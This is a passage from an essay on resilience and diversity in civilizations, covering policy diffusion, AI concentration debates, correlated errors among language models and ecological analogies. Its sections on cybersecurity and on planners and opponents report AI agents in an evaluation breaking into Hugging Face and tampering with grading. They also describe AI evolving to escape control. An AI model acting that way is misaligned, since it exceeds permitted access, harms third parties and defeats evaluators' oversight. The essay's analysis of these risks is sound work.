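Some evidence suggests that American states learn from each other. In *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006), Craig Volden studied a children's health insurance programme that let each state design its own version. Between 1998 and 2001, states were more likely to copy other states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. This is the kind of adaptation Brandeis hoped for, though the study covers only one programme, whose outcome was easy to measure.

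Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim studied more than 700 state policies over seven decades in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2022). Until about 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had it. Since then, it has been whether politically similar states have it. If states copy only their political allies, the country splits into two groups that learn little from each other, while a financial crisis or an epidemic can still spread easily between them.

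Even a government that runs its own experiment may ignore the result. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, by DellaVigna, Kim and Elizabeth Linos, covers 73 randomized trials in which 30 American cities tested changes to official communications, such as letters to residents. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones. They were much more likely to adopt a change to a message they already sent. Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1980 that free-riding gives local politicians weak incentives to experiment, because they bear the consequences of a failure while others can copy a success without taking the risk.

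A country can run policy experiments without independent centres. Since 1980, China has run many local trials under a central government that decides which ones to extend. Shaoda Wang and David Yang found in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021) that more than 80% of these trials took place in richer-than-average areas. Local politicians also helped the trials succeed by putting in extra resources that the country could not match when it adopted the policies everywhere. The central government did not fully allow for either problem. More independent provinces might report failures more honestly, but they might also refuse to take part.

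Overlapping agencies are another form of polycentricity. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication in government can provide backup, as it does in engineering. Whether it does depends on how the agencies' decisions combine. Suppose three regulators review new products, and each has an independent 0.1 chance of misjudging any product.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous product reaches the market | Chance that a safe product doesn't |
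|---|---|---|
| One regulator decides | 10% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Approval from any one is enough | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Having three regulators is far safer than having one if a company needs approval from all of them, but far more dangerous if the company can choose the most lenient. An assessor who counted regulators would give both systems the same score. The figures also assume that the regulators make mistakes independently, which is optimistic if all three rely on the same test data.

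American banking allows a rare comparison of overlapping regulators because state and federal supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks on a fixed schedule. Differences between the banks therefore can't explain differences in the ratings. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed. Having both supervisors probably exposed problems that one alone would have missed, but a bank that could choose its examiner would have had a reason to prefer the state.

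### When separation protects those in power

Modularity fails the choice test as a general measure. A ruler who blocks phone calls and travel between cities makes the country more modular. A protest in one city then cannot spread to the next, just as a fire cannot cross a firebreak. The country's score on Newman's measure would rise as its people lost the ability to act together, so the measure also fails the lock-in test.

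Polycentricity is a somewhat better measure, because a dictator can rarely tolerate centres of decision that he doesn't control. But the centres have to be independent in practice. A country with 50 provinces has only one centre if the ruler appoints all the governors and can dismiss them. A better indicator would be the number of decisions that the national government can't reverse alone, such as who runs a province's courts, police and elections. This number could fall years before a ruler was secure.

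Local independence can also protect local tyranny. After the 1890s, southern American states used their control of elections to keep most Black citizens from voting until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. The country had many centres of decision during those decades, but Black people in Mississippi had very little say in any of them, and it took national action to give them more. Polycentricity keeps people's options open only if they can influence at least one of the centres that govern them, or can move somewhere they would have that influence.

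### Should a few developers control the most capable AI?

People who work on AI policy also disagree over concentration and separation. Some favour nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. The tools for doing this include export controls on chips, licences for developers, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Others favour resilience, which here means preparing society to limit the damage from accidents and attacks.

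Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They first argue that nonproliferation can't work for long. The knowledge needed to build capable AI models is already widespread, states and rich organizations can afford to build them, and the cost keeps falling. To keep restricting them, governments would need unprecedented international cooperation and increasingly severe controls.

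They also argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, as worm writers did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on restricting access to models is also badly exposed if someone steals one. And if only a few companies have the expertise and access to study the best models, fewer people can do safety research on them.

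Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals by how much each depends on this view of AI. They expect that better early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and stronger democratic institutions would help whatever happens. But they concede that competition between developers, open models and having several regulators instead of one might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

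The case for concentration starts from harms that nobody can contain. Suppose each developer of a very dangerous system has an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With three developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 0.3%. With 300, it is about 26%. Adding developers makes everyone less safe because a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas adding pumps made the town in the earlier example safer because it needed only one to work. If developers also disagree about whether a release is safe, the most optimistic one decides for all, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse.

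The calculation doesn't depend much on the 0.1%, which Narayanan and Kapoor would object to because they think estimates of AI risk have no sound basis. For any small risk per developer, 100 times as many equally careful developers means nearly 100 times the risk, as long as the total stays small. A better objection is that developers might be less careful when there are only a few of them. A company with no serious competitor and no outside critics might take greater risks, and it might also gain enough power to threaten everyone else's choices.

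Much therefore depends on whether defences can contain the harm. On biological weapons, the 2025 essay argues that measures against existing threats, such as restricting dangerous materials, will also work against terrorists who use AI. This argument may become less reassuring as AI tools for biology improve. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) notes that scientists have recently used AI to produce novel viruses, and calls for layers of defence before such capabilities advance much further. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches, covering controls on biological data, AI tools and orders for synthetic DNA, along with detection, response and recovery.

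The argument has changed more in cybersecurity. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders, which would make wide access to AI an advantage. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI agents may shift the advantage to attackers and call for urgent action. They also admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

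That admission weakens both the case for spreading capable agents widely and the case for concentrating their development. If attackers gain more than defenders from such agents, spreading them widely is more dangerous than the 2025 essay assumed. But the agents involved belonged to one of the few leading developers that a policy of concentration would rely on, so limiting the number of developers does not guarantee that they will be careful.

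Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They want a wide range of defences, of which aligning AI models with human aims is only one, and they describe resilience as the most neglected. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) raise a similar concern in *Load-Bearing* about American infrastructure, where AI use is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

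The November position depends partly on Kapoor and colleagues' forecast that highly capable models will remain widely available. If they do, society will need other defences, whether or not nonproliferation would have been wise. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they reject preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. This position allows temporary limits on particular dangers, but it doesn't settle which capabilities a government should restrict or for how long.

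A civilization keeps more futures open when it can undo its mistakes. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall all the copies, whereas a government can lift a restriction later. This favours restricting the most dangerous capabilities first and releasing them when defences are ready. But a restriction is reversible only while someone can end it, and the few companies or governments that hold the technology could use the restriction period to become too powerful to regulate. A limit on models that can design viruses would carry much less of that danger than a general licence to build advanced AI, provided the limit had a fixed expiry date and could be renewed only by a body that the developers neither fund nor appoint.

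## Whether AI makes responses more alike or more varied

A hospital that uses one AI model to read scans might buy a second from another company to catch the first one's mistakes. The second model helps only if it gets different scans wrong. Similarly, a society whose banks, courts and newsrooms rely on a handful of models does not gain response diversity just because competing developers built them. Researchers can fairly easily test whether models make the same mistakes, because they can put the same questions to every model. It is harder to find out whether AI makes its users more alike, or helps them explore more widely and abandon old choices.

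### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. In one set of 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, pairs drawn from 71 models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the wrong options. In another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Pairs from the same company matched more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

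Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five accuracy bands and compared each one only with other developers' models in its band. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands. This matters because AI models are commonly used to grade other models, and a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will mark that mistake as correct. Nine models judging without an answer key gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

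Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Every firm may have been right to turn some of them down as unsuitable. In a fuller simulation, firms hired the best applicants when they used the newest models, which were more alike but also more accurate.

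In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against assuming that using one algorithm everywhere is bad because planting one crop everywhere is. They conclude that several algorithms provide better information than one, as long as each is about as good as the single algorithm they replace. The hiring simulation suggests that this condition matters, since a varied set of models that includes weak ones can do worse than a uniform set of good ones.

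Using several programs also gives some protection when their failures are correlated. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI and ran 48 working programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with an expected 115 if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every program had to follow. Even so, combining three programs by majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though it would have fallen below one if failures were independent.

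*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result by Nogueira and colleagues, who used twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The average correlation was 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. This measure exaggerates how alike the models are, because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Even two forecasters who independently answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

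### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Models may also fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the kind of data Kim and colleagues used and added an estimate of each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

However, the estimates of difficulty came from the models' own answers, so a question looks hard if every model makes the same mistake on it. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement. They found it after adding other companies' models, because some questions that had seemed hard for everyone were hard only for OpenAI's. They also proved that a flexible enough account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement, so there is no single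 correct figure for how alike models are.

For redundancy, how often two models fail together matters more than why. If both misread a patient's scan, the second model hasn't protected the patient, whether the cause was a shared flaw or a blurred scan. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If the models share a flaw, the hospital could look for a model with different training, but if the scan is blurred, it needs a better scan.

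### Answers to open-ended questions

Multiple-choice tests leave out the many requests that have no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 responses per prompt from each model and reported on 25 models in detail. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the similarity between embeddings, with 1 for a perfect match. Different models' responses to the same prompt averaged 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

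Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that responses to unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison, since any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using Jiang and colleagues' data, they compared pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original tests of how much models repeat themselves, so models do repeat themselves, but less than it first appeared.

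Rivers appeared in 90% of the original time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues checked, and in 80% of those from 15 newer models. But people have also compared time to a river since ancient times, and neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, then dropped the comparison because they suspected that AI had written most of them. A fair human baseline may have to come from text written before chatbots were common.

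Users can get more variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the responses became much more varied, as measured by their embeddings. Among the responses they could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### Predicting shared failures by compressing text

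If similarity in the meaning of models' responses is a poor guide to whether they fail together, a buyer who wants two models that fail differently needs another guide. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, drew on the ecological idea of response diversity and looked for clues in how models write. They collected about 190,000 responses from 38 models to Jiang and colleagues' 100 prompts, which let them compare 703 pairs of models.

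Their measure uses file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting patterns, so a text that resembles an earlier one takes up little extra space. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, then:

distance = [C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two responses compress to 600 and 500 bytes. If they share no patterns, the joined text compresses to 1,100 bytes and the distance is (1,100 − 500)/600 = 1. If they share some patterns and the joined text compresses to 900 bytes, the distance is 0.67. Two copies of the same text have a distance close to 0.

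This distance also depends on which characters a model uses. A model that fills its answers with emojis would look very different from one that doesn't, even if the two made the same mistakes. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times, which keeps the mix of characters but destroys their order, and measured the distances again. For each prompt, they used the shuffled distances to predict the real ones and took the difference between the predicted and real distances. The average difference shows whether two models order their text more or less differently than expected from their mix of characters.

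They then gave the models questions from ten separate benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. For each pair, they took the cases in which at least one model was wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this rate for chance:

κ = (observed rate − expected rate) / (1 − expected rate)

For example, suppose two models are each wrong 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least one is wrong in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 16%, so both are wrong in a quarter of the cases where at least one is. Suppose also that when two other models both get one of these questions wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 40% of the time. The expected rate is then 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, and an observed rate of 0.19 gives a κ of 0.10.

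Using other models' answers accounts for tempting wrong options. But the formula uses each model's average error rate, so it doesn't fully account for some questions being harder than others. Part of κ may therefore reflect question difficulty, as Jo and colleagues' work would suggest.

The more two models differed in how they ordered their text, the fewer mistakes they shared. After Tieman and Markou adjusted for capability and similarity of meaning, the correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, though clearly different from zero on only four. The table shows the average κ for the closest and most distant bands of model pairs, before those adjustments.

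| Pairs sorted by | Closest band | Most distant band |
|---|---|---|
| Order of text | 0.167 | 0.086 |
| Meaning | 0.141 | 0.139 |

Excess shared failure was 48% lower in the most distant band than in the closest when pairs were sorted by the order of their text, and almost the same when they were sorted by meaning. Tieman and Markou measured diversity and failure on different tasks, so this is a reasonable pass on the prediction test.

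The effect is modest, though. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between pairs that remains after the adjustments. It also depends on the method of analysis. Without the shuffling step, greater distance went with slightly more shared failure (a correlation of 0.101). In a comparison of ways to adjust for capability, the correlation was −0.143 using ranks but only −0.026 using a straight line. Tieman and Markou have a good reason to prefer ranks, because the relationship isn't a straight line, but another team should repeat the test with these choices fixed in advance.

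The study also did not test whether a team of dissimilar models performs better. It is even weaker evidence about a whole society, because it gives a model that a billion people use the same weight as one that hardly anyone uses. If nine in ten people rely on one model, most people will be exposed to the same mistakes, however different the other 37 models are.

### Do people who use AI become more alike?

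Spiro looked for AI's influence on human forecasters in 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards what the models would have said, but mainly because both were closer to the truth. Any remaining influence was too small to detect, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters were unusually skilled. Before ChatGPT, their errors already seemed to follow much the same pattern across topics as the models' errors, so the models may have learned some of these biases from people.

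In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser offered some writers story ideas from an AI model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative and enjoyable than stories written without AI, but the stories were also more alike. As with the two banks that each diversify, a choice that helps each person can make the group less varied.

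Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. More than 800 people saw ideas from earlier participants, from ChatGPT or from both, then added their own. Groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection, although the individual ideas were no more creative. The results may differ because Doshi and Hauser's writers used an AI idea as a starting point for a whole story, while Ashkinaze's participants saw several ideas and had to think of another. If so, the effect of AI on variety depends partly on how people use it. Both experiments used models that are now old.

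In the largest study of scientists, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. A likely explanation is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers to the same well-studied problems. The study is observational, and much of the AI it covers is older machine learning, so it can't show what today's AI agents will do. Agents that can gather new data might open up neglected topics.

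Organizations could also lose variety if they use AI to cut costs. For example, a system that minimizes a farm's costs using records from years without a drought would probably recommend dropping the second well and the hardy, low-yielding crop, unless the farmer told it to plan for drought. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that building AI into farming, energy and waste management could create path dependence, erode local knowledge and weaken the resilience of societies and ecosystems. They base this on a literature review and six interviews, which they offer as illustrations and not as proof.

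### Cheaper ways out of old choices

AI may also make it easier to reverse a choice people made long ago, such as which programming language to use. A company that starts in one language soon has hundreds of thousands of lines of code in it, and moving to a better one can take so long that nobody tries.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a set of tools for software developers, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising the AI model Claude moved the project, about 535,000 lines of code, in 11 days. GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the engineer who did most of the work, with a team's support, put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the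 job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

These cases show that some technical choices have become much easier to reverse, but it takes a fairly long inference to conclude that a civilization therefore has more futures open to it. Software is unusually easy to replace because engineers can run the old and new versions side by side and compare the results. Nobody can do that with a pension system or a constitution, and the people who benefit from the old version may block the new one.

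Being able to switch languages easily doesn't guarantee variety either. Both projects ended up in Rust, and if AI makes it easy for everyone to move to the language that currently looks best, software could become more uniform. The ability to leave a language would also depend on continued access to the AI models that make leaving easy.

### What to measure every year

Kim and colleagues urge the organizations that run AI leaderboards to track correlated errors continuously, which they could do with data they already collect. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) cites a cheaper test, a census that compares the answer choices of 44 language models. Because results depend on which models and questions researchers include, a yearly survey should keep some of both unchanged so that its figures are comparable from year to year.

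A rising correlation would not by itself mean that society had become less safe. In this invented example, two models improve while their remaining errors become more alike:

| | Each model is wrong | Both are wrong | Share of one model's errors that the other also makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Later year | 5% | 4% | 80% |

Joint failures have halved, so users are better off, but the second model now catches only a fifth of the first model's errors, down from three fifths. A survey should therefore report both the number of joint failures and the share of one model's errors that a second model would catch. If that share kept falling, organizations would need checks that don't depend on another AI model.

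The survey should also count users, so that it can estimate the chance that two people picked at random rely on models that give the same wrong answer. That chance would rise if models became more alike, or if everyone moved to the same model. Repeating Tieman and Markou's measure on the same prompts each year would show whether models were also writing more alike, though researchers would need new failure data to check that the link still held. To track variety among people, they could repeat the count of scientific topics and compare new writing with samples from before 2022. A fall in variety would be a warning, but they would need experiments to show that AI had caused it.

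Like other general measures of variety, these figures would fail the lock-in test, since a dictator could run his censorship on five AI models that never fail at the same time. A yearly drill would be a better indicator of optionality. An organization would replace the AI model behind one of its services and record the time, cost and errors. If the drills became slower and more expensive, the organization would be growing dependent on its supplier. Government agencies should also record whether a court or an elected legislature can order the replacement, because a dictator who can change models quickly gives his people no more choice.

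## Where civilizations differ from ecosystems

Unlike a forest or a population of bacteria, an organization can plan ahead for disruption, for example by scheduling a yearly drill in replacing its AI model. Findings about living things apply to a civilization only under premises that are easy to overlook: there are many similar lineages, future shocks will resemble past ones, nobody directs the shocks deliberately, there is time to recover between them, and people agree on what should survive. Advanced AI puts most of these premises in doubt and may also add evolving populations of AI systems.

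### One civilization and many lineages

Evolvability is a property of populations. In the experiment by Barnett and colleagues, copies of surviving lineages replaced the ones that failed, but one group died out when all eight of its lineages failed at once. Global civilization is like a group with only one lineage. It can learn from a famine or a bank collapse, but not from a failure that destroys it.

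The number of lineages also affects which risks are worth taking. Suppose 1,000 gamblers each stake everything they have, ten times in a row, on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. About six will win every time and end up with 1,024 times what they started with, so the group will be about six times as rich as before. A single gambler has a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) cites this problem, known as gambler's ruin, as a warning to engineers who maximize average performance. A strategy that works for a species with thousands of separate populations could be terrible for a civilization.

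The best reply is that civilization contains many lineages, since states, firms and cultures differ, copy one another and sometimes disappear. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) follows the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter in treating market competition as an evolutionary process. This reply works for failures that stay inside one country or firm, but not for a disaster that reaches everyone at once or a world power that imposes one constitution everywhere, because no outside society would be left to copy. Evolvability is therefore a better guide to how a civilization handles local mistakes than to whether it avoids mistakes that would permanently end its choices.

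### Robust to old shocks, fragile to new ones

Living things that have survived many droughts tend to be good at surviving them. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle used a simple forest model to study what happens when the danger changes. Each site on a 32 by 32 grid either has a tree or is empty. A spark, which is more likely to land in some places than others, burns any tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

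In a forest planted at random, the yield rises with tree density only up to a critical point, beyond which a single fire can sweep through most of the forest. If a designer instead adds trees one at a time, each where it raises the expected yield most, the gaps form firebreaks that are close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. The yield can then exceed 0.9. Carlson and Doyle call this highly optimized tolerance. Such a forest withstands the expected sparks very well, but a new pattern of sparks, or one missing piece of firebreak, can do great damage.

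In a smaller example, a forester divides a strip of forest into 11 patches with ten firebreaks, and each fire burns one whole patch. In the past, 99% of fires started in the left half. To show the size of the effect, the table gives the average share of the forest that one fire burns under three firebreak layouts.

| Where fires start | 10 patches left, 1 right | 8 left, 3 right | 11 equal patches |
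|---|---|---|---|
| 99% in the left half, as in the past | 5.5% | 6.4% | 9.1% |
| Evenly across the forest | 27.5% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| 99% in the right half | 49.6% | 16.6% | 9.1% |
| Wherever an arsonist can do most damage | 50% | 16.7% | 9.1% |

The first layout is the best possible for past conditions, and decades of records would support the forester's choice. If fires then became equally likely to start anywhere in the forest, average losses would be five times as high.

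The middle layout gives up a little in ordinary years to avoid most of this danger. When Newman and colleagues designed a simulated forest to avoid very large losses, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with more extreme caution, and fires that burned everything became impossible. They conjectured, but did not test, that these designs would also cope better with changes in where sparks land, and they noted that caution might reduce yield more in other models.

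Dividing control among several owners may help too. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divides the model forest among separate players. As the number of players grew, the forest became more uniform and its protection depended less on where lightning usually struck. With intermediate numbers of players, the forest withstood the expected pattern of lightning and was not very fragile to a change in that pattern. This supports polycentricity only modestly, since Carlson and Doyle described their original model as "at best remotely connected with forest management".

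The trade-off from control theory that Walker and colleagues cite is stricter. Suppose a ministry tries to hold some quantity on target, and each year it offsets half of the deviation it measured the year before:

deviation this year = outside push this year − 0.5 × deviation last year

A steady push of 9 then causes a deviation of only 6, because the ministry subtracts half of last year's 6. But if the push alternates between 9 and −9, the deviation alternates between 18 and −18, because each correction arrives as the push reverses. A ministry that offsets 80% of last year's deviation would reduce the steady deviation to 5 but increase the alternating one to 45.

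Let S be the factor by which these corrections multiply a disturbance of a given frequency. In the first case, S is 2/3 for the steady push and 2 for the alternating one. For a linear system that is stable both with and without corrections, and whose controller always reacts after a delay:

average of ln S over all frequencies = 0

Engineers know this result as Bode's integral. Any reduction at some frequencies requires amplification at others.

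The result covers only reactions to errors that have already happened. A ministry that knew about next year's push could cancel it before it did any harm, and a stockpile could make the push smaller.

Both results are relevant to AI because it has little precedent. Courts, licensing boards and safety inspectors developed their methods for technologies that usually took years to spread. Nobody has a long record of where AI's "sparks" land, or a forecast reliable enough for governments to act on in advance. The sensible response resembles the middle layout, which puts some of the protection in places where fires have been rare.

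A society also has to protect whatever makes it robust. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that complex organisms can tolerate large changes in their environment yet die easily when a microbe damages the mechanism that regulates them. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) argues that the complexity of highly evolved systems exists mainly to make them robust, but can also create new fragility. If a government relied on AI models to detect attacks by other AI models, a flaw in the detectors could leave it less safe than a simpler system would.

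### Planners and opponents

The last row of the table shows why opponents matter. Lightning strikes regardless of where the firebreaks are, so a forester who faces only lightning can plan for the average loss. An arsonist with a map will start a fire in the largest patch. An index that weights dangers by their past frequency measures protection against lightning, and it can give an excellent score while one large patch remains undefended.

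Nature has opponents too. Parasites evolve ways around immune systems, and bacteria evolve resistance to drugs. In a paper described in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn of a similar process in AI, where any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help escape that control.

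Human opponents are more dangerous in one respect, because they can find a weak point by reasoning, keep it secret and attack when the damage would be greatest. AI agents can also search for weak points. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's evaluation took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

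People have two advantages that ecosystems lack. They can deter or bargain with an opponent, though not a drought. They can also prepare for a disaster that has never happened, whereas natural selection acts only on differences in how organisms have fared.

Foresight can also close options. The physical and biological processes that keep a lake polluted don't respond to an ecologist's plans, but a ruler can work out which elections, alliances or newspapers might end his rule and block them in advance. The same AI tools that help a legislature compare reforms could help him identify reformers to arrest. Foresight therefore adds options only if many people can use it, including people who want to change the regime. An assessor listing the ways out of a regime could usefully record who gains if each one fails.

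### When conditions change faster than people can respond

Recovery takes time, so the interval between shocks matters as well as their size. Suppose each shock does 1 unit of damage, and a society repairs half of the remaining damage before the next shock. After many shocks, the damage peaks at about 2 units. If shocks of the same size come four times as often and repairs go no faster, the peaks approach 6.3 units. If the threshold is 3 units of damage, the society could survive the slower series indefinitely but would cross the threshold at the fourth shock of the faster one.

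Learning has a similar problem. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a law that takes two years to write would apply to models that can complete tasks 100 times as long as the models its drafters studied could.

AI may also change much faster than living things can. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolving AI systems could pass on traits they had acquired and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, notes that an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. Few biological findings about adaptation apply to a rival or a parasite that can change so much in one generation.

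Some protections against other dangers make this problem worse. MathisonSlee and colleagues report a hypothesis that resilience rises with diversity at first and then falls, because too much diversity and redundancy may stop a system from adapting quickly. A country with ten AI safety agencies might catch more mistakes than a country with one, but it might also spend months deciding which one should act.

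The best reply is that AI can speed up institutions too. If an engineer using AI can move half a million lines of code to a new language in 11 days, officials can probably replace outdated software or check a draft law for contradictions much faster than before. Many changes also can't happen until organizations adopt AI, so slow adoption delays the disruption as well as the response.

This reply is persuasive for work that is slow only because it takes a lot of labour, but much weaker for procedures that are slow on purpose. An election campaign gives voters time to hear both sides, and a long amendment process gives opponents a chance to organize. An AI model could draft a constitution in minutes, but ratifying it the same afternoon would remove the choice that the delay protects. A better way to respond quickly is to agree on emergency powers beforehand and have them expire within, say,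 90 days unless the legislature renews them. Officials could then act at once, and the slower procedure would still decide which measures last.

### Resilience of what, to what and for whom

As France's five republics showed, resilience depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* traces how ecologists came to think in terms of systems. In 1966 Holling wrote that nature had proved remarkably resilient. By 1973 he wrote of the resilience of systems, because ecologists who had borrowed methods from cybernetics and systems analysis now assumed that nature consisted of systems. This assumption causes little trouble for a lake, whose shore is a fairly good boundary. But when the subject is a civilization, the system could be the world economy, the present set of states or eight billion people, and an event that saves one of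 these might ruin another.

In *Why resilience is unappealing to social science*, Olsson, Jerneck and colleagues (2015) identify several ideas in resilience theory that cause tension with the social sciences, including system boundaries, equilibria, self-organization and function. Most people would agree that a heart's function is to pump blood, for example, but a ruler and his opponents may disagree about the function of the police. If the police keep working normally through a revolution, the ruler will see resilience and his opponents will see the main obstacle to change. Olsson and colleagues object to trying to unify the two fields under one theory, and recommend a pluralism that uses the social sciences' own core concepts.

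MathisonSlee and colleagues cite similar criticisms from others. In a 2015 paper, Blythe argued that societies differ enough from ecosystems to need a separate framework. Stojanovic and colleagues worried that a shared framework leaves out qualitative social research. The review concludes that researchers need to do more work before they can confirm that one framework fits both.

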